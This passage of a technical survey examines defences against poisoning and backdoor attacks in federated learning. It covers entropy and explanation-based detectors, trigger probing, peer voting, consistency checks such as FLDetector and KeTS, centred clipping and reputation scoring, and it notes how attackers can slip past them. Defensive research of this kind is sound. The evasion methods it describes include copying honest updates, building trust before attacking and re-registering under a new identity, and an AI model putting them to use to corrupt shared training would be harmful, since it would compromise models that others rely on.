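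This threshold can fail when there are many attackers. If honest participants have no shortfall and all attackers have the same one, the average rises with the attackers' share. Once attackers make up a third of participants, their shortfall is at most three times the average, so the server excludes nobody. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues found that the global model performed worse when the proportion of attackers was extreme, and they offer a version with fixed settings for that case.

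### Why ordinary accuracy misses backdoors

Loss and accuracy on ordinary examples reveal little about a backdoor. In Krauß and Dmitrienko's default test, nine of the 20 participants were attackers. All participants had the same mix of CIFAR-10 classes, and each attacker put a small pixel pattern on about a tenth of its training images.

| Model | Main-task accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
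| Global model at the start of the round | 62.99% | 1.90% |
| Honest local models, average | 57.58% | 4.56% |
| Poisoned local models, average | 57.84% | 85.13% |

The poisoned models were 0.26 percentage points more accurate than the honest ones. The server couldn't have detected this difference with 1,000 test images, because the standard error of a model's measured accuracy is then about 1.6 points. A larger test set would have made the measurement more precise, but it wouldn't have shown the poisoned models to be worse.

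The honest models were also 5.4 points less accurate than the global model they started from. Ten passes over one participant's data probably made each model overfit, an effect that averaging largely cancels. A server that accepted only updates that individually improved accuracy would therefore have rejected most of the honest participants. Ranking the updates, as Zeno does, avoids this problem but does not prevent the backdoor.

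Heavier poisoning was easier to detect. When attackers poisoned 30% of their images, their models averaged 54.58%, three points below the honest ones. But when the class mix varied between participants, poisoned models averaged slightly higher than honest ones (33.93% versus 33.15%), even though the attack success rate was 82.00% for poisoned models and 10.42% for honest ones.

Rare inputs cause the same difficulty without any trigger. If a disease accounts for 0.5% of cases, a validation set of 1,000 contains about five examples. Getting all five wrong lowers a model's accuracy by half a percentage point, which is well within the random error. Measuring accuracy separately for each class would help, but five examples are too few for a precise estimate, and the server may have no examples of a rare subgroup such as green cars.

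### Confidence and entropy

A server with unlabelled data can still measure how certain a model is. The usual measure is the entropy of its predicted probabilities,

*H* = −(*p₁* ln *p₁* + *p₂* ln *p₂* + …).

With ten classes, a model that gives each a probability of 0.1 has an entropy of 2.30. One that gives a single class 0.9 and divides the rest equally has an entropy of 0.54. The entropy is the same whether or not the favoured class is correct.

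*Sageflow* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2021) filters out models whose predictions on public data have high entropy, because models that attackers have damaged by editing the weights tend to be uncertain on all inputs. Training on wrong labels can produce a model that is confident but wrong, so Sageflow also gives less weight to models with a high loss, which requires the server to have labels. A backdoored model passes both checks because it is confident and correct on ordinary inputs.

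*Mitigating Malicious Attacks in Federated Learning via Confidence-aware Defense* (Li, Papageorgiou and colleagues, 2024) uses "confidence" in a different sense, calculating it from the loss on labelled examples. The score is 1 when the loss equals that of a uniform guess, and higher when the loss is lower. The server rescales the participants' average scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, divides them into two clusters, and excludes the participants in the lower one. Because of the rescaling, some participants end up in the lower cluster even when nobody attacks.

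In one reported test, 50 participants trained a model on moderately uneven CIFAR-10 data, and half of them carried out the attack from *A Little Is Enough*. The model reached 64.4% accuracy, compared with 12.9% under plain averaging. With three quarters of the participants malicious, the figures were 56.8% and 10.6%.

Each participant computes its confidence score on its own private data and uploads the score with the model, so the server can't check it. In the experiments, attackers falsified their weights but reported the resulting scores accurately, which a real attacker has no reason to do. Li and colleagues didn't test backdoors, and a participant that trains successfully on triggered images could truthfully report high confidence.

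### Random inputs

DeepSight, whose update energies appeared in the previous section, also includes a signal that needs no real data. The server feeds *N* random inputs *x₁*, *x₂* and so on to both the participant's model and the global model. For each class *i* it computes the division difference,

*DDifᵢ* = (1/*N*) · the sum over *m* of *pᵢ*(*x*ₘ; local model) / *pᵢ*(*x*ₘ; global model).

If the global model gives three classes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on one random input, and the local model gives 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, the ratios of local to global probability are 0.8, 0.67 and 2.0. The average ratios over many inputs show which classes local training made more likely.

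Division differences work even when the inputs are noise, because training on more examples of a class raises its output bias, which is added to the class's score for every input. Participants with a similar mix of labels should therefore have similar division differences, and DeepSight uses these differences to group participants. Like the biases, division differences don't show whether the labels are correct.

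The average is also sensitive to small denominators. Suppose that on one of 100 inputs, the global model gives a class a probability of 0.001 and the local model gives it 0.1. The ratio for that input is 100, which raises the average from 1 to about 2 even if the two models agree on the other 99 inputs.

### Explaining the predictions

Explanation methods identify which parts of an input led to a prediction. In *SHERPA*, Sandeepa, Siniarski and colleagues use SHAP, which divides a model's output among the input features. A feature's share is the change in the output when that feature is added, averaged over all possible orders of adding the features.

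Suppose a model outputs 0.1 with neither of two features, 0.5 with only the first, 0.3 with only the second and 0.9 with both. The first feature adds 0.4 if it is added first and 0.6 if it is added second, so its share is the average, 0.5. The second feature's share is 0.3, and the shares add up to the total change of 0.8. A 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit has 784 features and far too many combinations to try, so practical versions of SHAP approximate the shares.

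SHERPA works as follows:

1. The server runs every uploaded model on the same few inputs and computes a map of feature shares for each class.
2. It groups all these maps with HDBSCAN, the clustering algorithm that FLAME uses. Maps for the same class should fall into one group, whichever honest participant they come from.
3. If a group contains maps for different classes, the server adds to the suspicion score of the participants involved.
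4. It excludes participants whose score reaches the average and reduces the weight of the others according to their scores.

In tests with 20 participants, half of whom trained on random labels, SHERPA classified 95% of participants correctly on handwritten digits and 93% on pictures of clothing. On two datasets of network traffic, it classified 87% and 85% correctly, and wrongly flagged 24% and 16% of honest participants. In a separate comparison on handwritten digits, where 80% of participants were malicious, it caught every attacker and wrongly flagged 10% of honest participants.

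The method can tolerate a malicious majority when attackers train on random labels, because their models produce disorderly maps that form a separate, mixed group. The honest groups stay uniform however few honest participants there are. Attackers who swap two classes don't form a separate group. In a test where three of ten participants swapped the labels 1 and 7, the attackers' maps for "7" joined the honest maps for "1", and their maps for "1" joined the honest maps for "7". As published, the scoring rule adds a mark for every map in a mixed group, so honest participants and attackers would get equal marks. The code may handle this differently, but a rule that treated the more common label in each group as correct would depend on an honest majority.

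A few inputs may be enough when there are many classes, but not when there are two. When the models classified faces as male or female, detection was 56% accurate with one input, little better than chance, and 94% accurate with five. On handwritten digits, using ten inputs instead of one raised the computing time from 0.5 to 5.1 seconds.

The server can use random or blank inputs if it has no trusted data. SHERPA's detection tests all used false labels and no triggers, so it may miss backdoors. GradCAM-AE's heat maps may also miss them, as may the related method in *Exploring Visual Explanations for Defending Federated Learning against Poisoning Attacks* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2025).

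### Combining weights with internal activations

A backdoor may alter the activations inside the network even when it leaves the predictions on ordinary inputs unchanged. In *Two Heads Are Better than One*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2025) examine both the weights and these activations, using a method they call GeminiGuard.

The server first describes each participant by its full weights, the sum of its cosine similarities to the others, and the sum of its distances from them. It clusters the participants and removes those that are far from every cluster's centre. It then runs the remaining models on a small dataset of its own and records the activations at several layers. Participants whose activations are closer to everyone else's get higher trust scores, which determine how much each model counts in the average.

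The first step removes isolated models, but attackers who send similar updates can form a cluster and pass. The second step, which measures agreement with the other participants, must catch them. Lyu and colleagues assume that attackers make up fewer than half of the participants. They found that activations distinguished honest from malicious models less clearly when the data were uneven, though the two usually remained separable.

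The tests covered nine attacks, four datasets and five kinds of uneven data, including extra noise in some participants' images and differences in how many examples each participant had. Lyu and colleagues report that earlier defences had rarely been tested on more than two of these kinds, and that existing defences generally performed much worse across all five. In one backdoor test on CIFAR-10, in which each participant had only some of the classes, the attack success rate was 0.18% with GeminiGuard and above 10% with the other defences. This is evidence that activations provide useful information beyond the weights, but it comes from the method's developers, and the server's dataset was again balanced and representative.

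### Probing for an unknown trigger

If the server knew the trigger, it could easily detect the backdoor by adding the trigger to some test images and checking whether the predictions change. Searching for an unknown trigger is impractical. A three-by-three patch of black and white pixels has 512 possible patterns and fits into a CIFAR-10 image in 900 places, giving 460,800 possible triggers. Trying each one on 100 images with 20 uploaded models would require more than 900 million model runs per round. This count excludes coloured patches, larger patches and natural features.

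*BackdoorIndicator* (Songze Li and Yanbo Dai, 2024) has the server train the global model on a harmless task before sending it out. The task is to assign chosen labels to images unlike anything in the real data. Honest training tends to erase this task, while training in a backdoor with the same target label tends to preserve it, probably because the task and the backdoor both teach the model to assign unusual inputs to that class. The server then tests each returned model on the task and flags those that perform it too well.

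The server doesn't need to know the trigger, but it has to modify the model that everyone receives. The signal also depends on how much a participant trains. A free rider who returns the global weights unchanged preserves the planted task perfectly, and an honest participant with few examples may preserve most of it, even though neither has planted a backdoor.

### Asking other participants

Participants' labelled data together cover more cases than any dataset a server is likely to hold. In *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020), the server sends the new global model to a group of participants. Each compares the model's errors in every class with those of earlier accepted models and votes on whether to keep it. If enough vote against it, the server discards the model. Because participants vote on the combined model, the result doesn't identify the attacker.

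Evaluators can lie by rejecting a good model or approving a poisoned one. If the server discards a model when at least *q* evaluators reject it, *q* liars can block every honest round. To prevent this, *q* must be larger than the number of liars. But if the liars approve a poisoned model, the server discards it only when at least *q* honest evaluators reject it. With three liars among ten evaluators, at least four honest ones must reject it. If only two hospitals treat the disease that the attack affects, the server accepts the poisoned model even though both vote against it.

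Drawing evaluators at random makes this harder. If 30% of a large population is malicious, a random group of ten contains four or more malicious evaluators about 35% of the time. Raising *q* to six reduces the chance that they can block a round to about 5%, but six honest evaluators must then detect the attack. Voting cannot detect a backdoor whose artificial trigger is absent from every honest participant's data, unless the backdoor also changes the model's errors on ordinary inputs.

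*CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022) has participants examine the individual uploaded models rather than the combined one. They compare the models' hidden-layer activations on their own data, which can reveal a backdoor even without its trigger. The server then clusters the participants' votes to remove those of dishonest evaluators, which again requires an honest majority. Because uploaded models can reveal private data, the checks run inside trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that even the computer's owner can't inspect. Every evaluator needs hardware that supports them.

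DTrust doesn't count votes. Ongun, Boboila and colleagues (2022), in *CELEST*, designed it for organisations that jointly train a model to recognise malicious web traffic. Each participant keeps a small "trust dataset" and tests every new global model on it. It raises an alarm if the loss has risen too far above the lowest value so far, measured as

(current loss − lowest loss) / lowest loss.

It then sends the trust dataset to the server, which checks that the data are genuine, for example with the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. If an earlier global model did much better on the same data, the server leaves out one participant at a time and calculates how much the loss falls. It removes any participant whose absence lowers the loss by more than a threshold.

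If the server can verify the data behind a complaint, it can reject false alarms, and one justified complaint is enough even if many other participants lie. But the method depends on outside evidence of the correct labels. A server can use existing services to confirm that a web address spreads malware, but it would find a hospital's diagnoses much harder to verify. A participant that complains also has to hand over some of its data, which federated learning is meant to avoid.

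The tests used traffic from two universities to simulate 30 participants. Five attackers trained the model to classify a certain kind of malicious traffic as harmless and enlarged their updates to increase the effect. Five other participants had examples of that traffic with correct labels. Ongun and colleagues measured detection by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector.

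| Traffic the attackers disguised | No defence | DTrust | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of data | 0.11 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Attack on home routers | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Exploit of the ThinkPHP web software | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

DTrust detected the poisoning within four rounds each time, while clipping long updates left the first score at 0.11. These attacks were crude, and five participants already had examples that could expose them. Leaving out one participant at a time could also fail against several attackers. If four poisoned updates are enough to mislead the model, removing a fifth barely changes the loss, so each attacker looks harmless when removed alone.

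## A participant's consistency over training rounds

A server that compares each participant's updates with that participant's earlier ones can tolerate unusual data, such as the children's clinic's, as long as the data stay much the same. FoolsGold also uses past updates, but it adds them up for each participant and compares the totals between participants.

Even an honest participant's updates change from round to round, because each round starts from a different global model. The server has to estimate how much change to expect.

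### Predicting the next update

Suppose a model has one weight *w*, and a participant's loss is ½*h*(*w* − *c*)², where *c* is the value that best fits the participant's data and *h* is the curvature, or how sharply the loss rises on either side of *c*. The gradient is *h*(*w* − *c*), so if the global weight moves by Δ*w*, the gradient changes by *h*Δ*w*, whatever the value of *c*.

Suppose *h* is 0.5 and the global weight moves from 0 to 1 between the first and second rounds. A general hospital with *c* = 4 has a gradient of −2 in the first round and −1.5 in the second. The clinic, with *c* = −2, has gradients of 1 and 1.5. The gradients push the weight in opposite directions, but both rise by 0.5, so a server that has *h* can predict each participant's second gradient exactly from its first.

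*FLDetector* (2022) applies this idea to whole networks. With many weights, the curvature becomes a matrix called the Hessian, *H*, whose entries measure how the gradient for one weight changes when another weight changes. The prediction for participant *i* in round *t* is

predicted *gᵢ*(*t*) = *gᵢ*(*t* − 1) + *H* · (*w*(*t*) − *w*(*t* − 1)),

where *g* is the gradient, which points the opposite way from the update *u*.

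For a network with 1.3 million weights, *H* has about 1.7 trillion entries, far too many to compute. L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method, instead uses recent changes in the weights and gradients to estimate the product of *H* and a vector. With one weight, this amounts to dividing the change in the gradient, 0.5, by the change in the weight, 1.

The server then scores the participants:

1. It measures the distance between each participant's predicted and actual update.
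2. It divides each distance by the sum of all participants' distances in that round. This keeps rounds in which every prediction is poor from dominating the score.
3. It averages the result over the last ten rounds.
4. It uses the Gap statistic, a test for the number of clusters, to check whether the scores form more than one group. If they do, it splits them into two with k-means and flags the group with the higher scores.

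The check in step 4 lets the server conclude that no participant is malicious, whereas STAR-FL and FedTrident always mark one of their two clusters as malicious.

FLDetector uses one Hessian for all participants, so it can still penalise participants with unusual data. If the clinic's true curvature is 0.8, its gradients are 1.6 and 2.4, but the shared value of 0.5 predicts a second gradient of 2.1. *FedRecover* (2022), a method for repairing a poisoned model from stored updates, tried a shared Hessian and found the repaired model could be little better than random guessing. Detection needs less precision than repair, since the attackers' errors only have to be larger than everyone else's. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) estimated a separate Hessian for each participant and kept the sliding window.

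*FLDetector* reports accurate detection on MNIST (handwritten digits), FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, in experiments where every participant took part in every round. Its proof assumes that all participants' data come from one distribution, so it doesn't cover the clinic, whose data differ from the others'.

Later work is less favourable. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that FLDetector could not identify attackers accurately in many cases. It attributed this to non-IID data, the condition that comparing a participant with its own past should handle best. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* reports a similar problem with existing detectors in general, which often flag honest participants, especially when untargeted and targeted attacks occur together.

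The one-weight example suggests another reason for failure. A participant that trains as instructed on relabelled images has a different *c*, just as the clinic does. The prediction doesn't depend on *c*, so this participant's updates are as predictable as an honest one's. FLDetector's prediction errors should be large mainly for attackers who recalculate their updates each round to suit the circumstances.

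### Comparing consecutive updates

Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025), in *KeTS*, use a simpler test that compares each update with the same participant's previous one. Let *S* be the cosine between the two. If *S* is at least zero, the distance factor is

*d* = (1 − *S*) + ‖*u*(*t*) − *u*(*t* − 1)‖.

Every participant starts with a trust score of 1, which falls by β · *d* in each round the participant joins, where β is 0.1. If *S* is negative, the score drops to zero at once. The server never again selects a participant whose score is zero, and it selects the others more often the higher their scores are.

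Suppose the clinic's update changes from (0.2, 1.0) to (0.3, 0.9). The cosine between the two updates is 0.99 and the distance is 0.14, so *d* is 0.15 and the clinic's trust score falls to 0.985. If the careful attacker N changes its update from (0.6, −0.4) to (0.1, −0.7), *d* is 0.92 and its score falls to 0.91. But if N sends (0.6, −0.4) in both rounds, *d* is zero and its score stays at 1, higher than the clinic's.

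The server decides whose updates to use by applying kernel density estimation to the trust scores. It replaces each score with a small bell-shaped curve and adds the curves up. The total has peaks where scores cluster and valleys between the peaks. The server averages only the updates from participants whose scores are above the last valley before 1.

Gangwal and colleagues tested KeTS with 100 participants, 20 of them malicious. In each round, 80 of the 100 took part. The data were moderately uneven, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. The six attacks included two versions each of Min-Max and Min-Sum, and the attackers could see the honest updates.

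| Main-task accuracy | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attack | 83.77% | 61.30% |
| KeTS, no attack | 83.67% | 61.31% |
| KeTS, under each attack | above 82% | above 60% |

On average, KeTS beat the best of four older defences by more than 24% on MNIST and 14% on Fashion-MNIST. FLTrust matched it on MNIST only when the server held more than 2,000 examples, over three times as many as a participant had.

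These conditions probably favoured a consistency test. An accuracy of 84% on handwritten digits is low; the model in Baruch and colleagues' digit test reached 95.6% even under attack. The networks may therefore still have been improving steadily, with each honest update pointing in much the same direction as the last. Honest participants' cosines were close to 1, which fits this explanation. Gangwal and colleagues stopped after 50 rounds because the loss was by then falling only slightly.

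Honest updates can reverse direction later in training. Suppose the clinic's best value is *c* = 1 and the global weight overshoots it, moving from 0.8 to 1.1. With *h* = 0.5, the clinic's gradient changes from −0.1 to 0.05. FLDetector predicts this change exactly because it accounts for the movement of the global model. KeTS does not, so it would compute a cosine of −1 and exclude the clinic permanently. A large network is unlikely to overshoot in every direction at once, but the risk should grow as training converges.

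Gangwal and colleagues acknowledge that KeTS will misclassify label flipping as honest training, because a corrupted dataset produces consistent updates. They suggest adding a defence such as the median or the trimmed mean. Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker that is even harder to identify. It copies one honest participant's updates, so it is exactly as consistent as that participant. The copying gives that participant's data too much influence over the model.

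### How long to remember

A participant's trust score in KeTS can only fall. With β at 0.1, an average distance factor of 0.2 reduces the score to zero after 50 rounds, the length of the tests, so a longer training run would need a smaller β. By contrast, FLDetector calculates suspicion scores from only the last ten rounds. *FLDetector* shows that intermittent attackers' scores fall again once they stop attacking.

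A common compromise is exponential memory, in which old evidence fades gradually. (Beta-distribution reputation, another approach, counts good and bad results separately.) Let *r* be a participant's reliability value and *s* its score in the current round, from 0 to 1:

*r*(new) = 0.9 · *r*(old) + 0.1 · *s*.

If a participant starts at *r* = 1 and scores zero in one round, *r* falls only to 0.9, and ten perfect rounds bring it back to 0.97. This suits a hospital with one faulty batch of data. But a participant that turns malicious and scores zero ten rounds in a row still has an *r* of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If the server multiplies its updates by *r*, those ten rounds give the attacker as much influence as 5.9 rounds at full weight.

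| Weight on the old value | *r* after one zero score | *r* after ten zero scores | Influence over the ten rounds, in full-weight rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 5.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 9.5 |

A shorter memory limits the attacker's influence but halves an honest participant's weight after one odd round. No setting avoids this trade-off, because an attacker's first bad round looks the same as an honest participant's. Intermittent attacks are also hard to detect. If the running score gives past rounds a weight of 0.9, a participant that scores 0 in every fifth round and 1 in the others never has a running score below about 0.76. An honest participant with an occasional fault could have the same record.

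### Remembering updates instead of scores

The server can also use past rounds without scoring anyone. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that it has to use them in some form. They considered rules whose result would not change if the server shuffled the participants' names every round, such as Krum, Bulyan, the median and the trimmed mean. For any such rule, there is a problem on which some error remains however long training lasts, in proportion to the share of attackers and the variance of the noise in honest updates. An attacker's small pushes can look like noise in one round but add up over many.

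Their remedy is momentum. Each participant sends a running average of its gradients, using the same kind of formula as exponential memory:

*m*(new) = β · *m*(old) + (1 − β) · *g*.

β is the weight on past rounds. With β = 0.9, independent noise from round to round eventually shrinks to 23% of its original standard deviation, while a constant shift keeps its full size. A constant shift of one standard deviation, as in the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, therefore equals 4.4 standard deviations of the reduced noise.

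Momentum makes the clinic stand out too, because the clinic's data also pull the model in a constant direction, which is easier to see once momentum has reduced the noise. The proof assumes that all participants' data come from one distribution, and Karimireddy and colleagues warn that methods relying on this assumption may fail in federated learning.

They combined momentum with centred clipping. In each step, the server calculates

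*v*(new) = *v* + average of (*uᵢ* − *v*) · min(1, τ / ‖*uᵢ* − *v*‖).

The reference *v* is normally the previous round's result, and τ is the limit on each update's difference from it. Suppose the previous result was (0.8, 0.4), the honest average in the two-weight example, and τ is 0.5. With the crude attacker M in the round, one step gives (0.74, 0.34), instead of the (0.04, 0.20) from plain averaging. With N instead of M, the result is (0.82, 0.26), where the second weight is only slightly better than the 0.24 from plain averaging. The server shortens N's difference from the reference to 0.5, but it does the same to the clinic's.

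The reference *v* needs to be close to the honest average. At the start of training, *v* might be (0, 0), and one step with M present would then give only (0.21, 0.14). Karimireddy and colleagues prove that a single step is enough if the starting point is close to the honest average. Their guarantee covers at most 10% attackers. At 10%, it allows an error of 20 times the typical distance between two honest updates, though they did not try to tighten the constants.

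Centred clipping did better in experiments than this bound implies. On CIFAR-10, with five of 25 participants using the *A Little Is Enough* attack, it was nearly as accurate as training without an attack. It also did well against inner-product manipulation with 11 attackers. The results barely changed as τ ranged from 0.1 to 1,000. This stability doesn't extend to every attack, since centred clipping collapsed against enlarged, reversed updates in Ergisi and colleagues' tests.

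The reference also isn't secret, because participants can work it out from the models they receive. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) reported that attackers who take it into account can get around centred clipping.

### Credibility scores in BRCA

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning via Credibility Assessment on Non-IID Data* (Zhai, Ren and colleagues, 2021) describes another way to score participants, based partly on their own data. Each participant gives the server a small share of its data, and the server measures the loss of that participant's model on those examples, so a children's clinic's model doesn't have to do well on adult patients. The server also runs the weights of the model's last convolutional layer through an autoencoder trained to reconstruct normal weights. The credibility score is a weighted sum of the two results. The server sets every score below the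 average to zero, which normally excludes some participants even without an attack.

The method, called BRCA, computes credibility afresh in every round, so a good or bad record has no direct effect. Its memory is elsewhere. The server continues training the autoencoder on models it has accepted, and it blends the old global model into the new one:

*W*(new) = α · *W*(old) + (1 − α) · (credibility-weighted average of the uploaded models).

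This slows the damage from a poisoned round, and also the progress from an honest one.

Zhai and colleagues tested ten participants on CIFAR-10, two of them malicious. The attackers sent the same value for every weight, reversed and enlarged their weights, or added noise. When each participant had only one class of images, BRCA reached 43% to 53% accuracy, while Krum stayed at about 10%. With evenly divided data, BRCA reached 71% to 72% and Krum about 70%.

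The credibility scores probably didn't produce this advantage. BRCA also trains the combined model on the shared data, and Zhai and colleagues list how much accuracy this step added in 12 settings. All 12 gains equal the difference in accuracy between BRCA and an older anomaly detector called Abnormal. For example, with one class per participant and identical weights, BRCA reached 52.9% and Abnormal 17.8%, and the reported gain is 35.1 points. Either BRCA without this step was no more accurate than Abnormal, or Zhai and colleagues used the wrong baseline.

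The attackers in these tests altered weights but not the shared data. An attacker who relabels images could share examples with the same false labels, and the attacker's model would then have a low loss on them.

### Participants with short records

A consistency check needs participants to return. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, point out that most earlier research on robustness has the server ask every participant for an update in every round, whereas federated learning usually draws a small sample. They give a condition for choosing a sample large enough that attackers are unlikely to exceed a tolerated number in any round. If *q* is the tolerated share of attackers in the sample, *a* their share of all participants, *T* the number of rounds and *p* the required probability of success, the sample must contain at least

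ln(*T* / (1 − *p*)) / *D*, where *D* = *q* ln(*q*/*a*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *a*)),

or else include everyone. If 10% of participants are malicious and the server wants to be 99% sure that they never exceed 40% of the sample in 500 rounds, it needs 35 participants per round.

The number of participants sampled per round doesn't grow with the federation. If a server draws 35 of 10,000 participants per round, it sees each one fewer than twice in 500 rounds on average. Attackers are then unlikely to make up a majority of the sample in any round, but the server can't fill FLDetector's ten-round window. If a participant returns after hundreds of rounds, the global model has changed so much that an estimate based on recent curvature may be useless.

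*SecureAFL* (2026) addresses a related problem in asynchronous training, where updates arrive one at a time. The server checks each arriving update against that participant's history and estimates what the absent participants would have sent. In the first round, the server has no history. If the server rejects an update, it uses only the estimates, but an estimate based on an attacker's past updates is also malicious. The server therefore uses a robust rule instead of a plain average to combine the estimates.

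KeTS gives every newcomer a trust score of 1, so an excluded attacker who can register under another name regains full trust at once. Starting newcomers at zero would remove this advantage, but honest newcomers would then gain trust slowly. With exponential memory and a weight of 0.9, they would need ten perfect rounds to reach 0.65. Karimireddy and colleagues show that if attackers can change identity from round to round, their impossibility result applies to every method, including those with memory. They propose registering participants in advance, perhaps with identification. This would be easy for hospitals and banks but harder for a service with millions of anonymous phones.

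### Changes in conduct and in data

A participant can also build an honest record before it attacks. When Gangwal and colleagues had attackers start partway through training, their new updates pointed away from their old ones, and KeTS immediately set the attackers' trust scores to zero. It did the same when attackers stopped and began training honestly. A hospital that repairs a fault in its software could therefore be permanently excluded because its corrected updates differ from its earlier ones.

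These were abrupt changes. KeTS compares each update only with the one before it, so it can't detect gradual drift over many small steps. FLDetector can also miss a lasting change. If a participant switches to relabelled data and keeps using them, the first prediction after the switch is wrong, but the next one starts from the poisoned update and is accurate again, so the single large error counts for only a tenth of the score.

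By the time a server flags an attacker, the global model may already contain the attacker's earlier updates. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* notes that honest participants who continue training from that model would be building on a damaged model. Retraining from scratch without the attackers would be ideal, but it takes a lot of computation.

FLForensics, the method in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, looks for the attackers after the attack has succeeded. It starts from an input that the finished model gets wrong and goes back through stored records of training. Its detection accuracy was at or near 100% in every experiment. However, it requires the server to store those records and someone to notice the wrong prediction.

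Honest data can change too, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or a flu season begins. FLDetector tolerates a single such change, for the same reason it can miss a switch to poisoned data. KeTS permanently reduces the participant's trust, and excludes the participant if its update turns by more than 90 degrees. Each participant in the KeTS tests kept one fixed dataset, so the results don't cover such changes. On a phone keyboard, where people type about something new every day, each round could bring another error in predicting a user's update, and the users with the most varied writing would look the least reliable.

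## Turning measurements into a reliability value

Signals come in different units. A Krum score is a squared distance, a cosine lies between −1 and 1, and a loss has no upper limit. The server has to put them on a common scale before it can combine them or use the same threshold from round to round.

### Normalising signals

The textbook method subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, but an attacker's extreme score inflates both. When M takes part in the two-weight example, the Krum scores are 0.16 for A, 0.40 for B and C, 2.00 for D and 28.24 for M. Their mean is 6.2 and their standard deviation 11.0, so M lies only two standard deviations above the mean. No value among *n* can lie more than √(*n* − 1) standard deviations from the mean, so a server that flags participants beyond three standard deviations can't flag anyone in a round with ten or fewer participants.

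Extreme values have little effect on the median or on the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the values from their median. Here the median is 0.40 and the MAD is 0.24, so M lies 116 MADs above the median and D lies 6.7 above it. If N replaces M, the median and the MAD don't change, so D stays at 6.7 and N is at 2.7. Normalising makes M obvious, but it can't change the order of the scores, so D still looks worse than N.

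Bouchiha and Blanc (2026), in *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning*, turn such values into a number between 0 and 1:

scaled *s* = (*s* − median) / (MAD + ε),

soft trust = 1 / (1 + exp(scaled *s* / τ)).

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero, and τ sets how sharply trust falls. With τ = 1, the Krum scores give N a soft trust of 0.06 and D 0.001, while with τ = 5 the values are 0.37 and 0.21. A participant exactly at the median always gets 0.5, so soft trust isn't the probability that a participant is honest. When more than half of the scores nearly coincide, the MAD is close to zero and trivial differences produce huge scaled values.

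Ranks don't depend on the units of the scores. M ranks last whether its score is 28 or 2,800. But some participant ranks last in every round, even one without attackers, and a rank doesn't show how far behind that participant is.

### Exclusion or a smaller weight

A server can exclude everyone beyond a threshold, exclude a fixed number of participants, or give suspicious participants less weight.

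Multi-Krum excludes a fixed number of participants per round, even when nobody attacks. Bouchiha and Blanc tested it with 20 participants, of whom the server kept 13, so without attackers it excluded 35% of honest participants. When six participants attacked from the first round, the false-positive rate was 7%, or one in 14 honest participants. When the attack began in round 60, the rate was 26%. Bouchiha and Blanc suggest that a late start gives attackers more time to blend in. A simpler explanation is that the server excluded seven honest participants in every round before the attack began.

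*FLARE* (2025) multiplies each participant's contribution by its reputation instead of fully including or excluding it. If a server gives both D and N half weight, the combined update is (0.85, 0.23). Excluding both gives (1.00, 0.20), and excluding only N gives the honest average of (0.80, 0.40). Half weights therefore reduce the harm of misjudging D, but N's update still counts at half weight. A small weight also limits an attacker's influence only if the server limits the length of updates, since an attacker can cancel a weight of one tenth by making its update ten times as long. *FLARE* therefore clips updates before averaging them.

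### Beta reputation

Muñoz-González, Co and Lupu (2019), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging*, built an early reputation system for security. Their method, Adaptive Federated Averaging (AFA), first reduces each round to a good or bad outcome for every participant:

1. The server averages the uploaded models, weighted by reliability and number of examples, and computes each model's cosine with the average.
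2. If the mean cosine is below the median, it marks as bad any model more than ξ standard deviations below the median.
3. Otherwise, it marks models more than ξ standard deviations above the median. A huge update can dominate the average and so have a suspiciously high cosine with it.
4. It removes the bad models and repeats the test with a larger ξ until it finds no more.

The second part of AFA treats the probability that a participant sends good updates as an unknown number with a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. The distribution starts with parameters α₀ and β₀, and the server adds 1 to the first after each good outcome and 1 to the second after each bad one. After *g* good and *b* bad outcomes, the reliability value is the mean of the distribution:

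*p* = (α₀ + *g*) / (α₀ + β₀ + *g* + *b*).

With AFA's setting of α₀ = β₀ = 3, a newcomer has a value of 0.5. Eight good outcomes and two bad ones raise it to 11/16, or 0.69. The server permanently blocks a participant once the Beta distribution gives a probability above 95% that the value is 0.5 or less. For a newcomer, five bad outcomes in a row bring that probability to 94.5% and six bring it to 96.7%, so blocking takes at least six rounds. Muñoz-González and colleagues report a minimum of five, perhaps because they counted from zero.

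AFA compares complete models, but the same test works on the updates in the example. With N present, the cosines have a median of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.21, so with ξ = 2 the threshold is 0.53. The server removes D, whose cosine of 0.48 is below the threshold, and keeps N, whose cosine is 0.63. N also passes the second test, which the server runs without D. If this happens in six successive rounds, the server blocks D, the children's clinic, while N's reliability value rises to 0.75. The error comes from the test outcomes, which the Beta formula summarises correctly.

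In the 2019 experiments, 30% of the participants were bad, and all participants had data from the same distribution. AFA blocked every bad participant on three of the four datasets. On CIFAR-10 it blocked all those who sent random weights and at least 90% of those who relabelled all their data as one class, but at most 20% of those with noisy images. The noisy participants did not visibly reduce accuracy. These attacks were crude, and Muñoz-González and colleagues left backdoors for later work.

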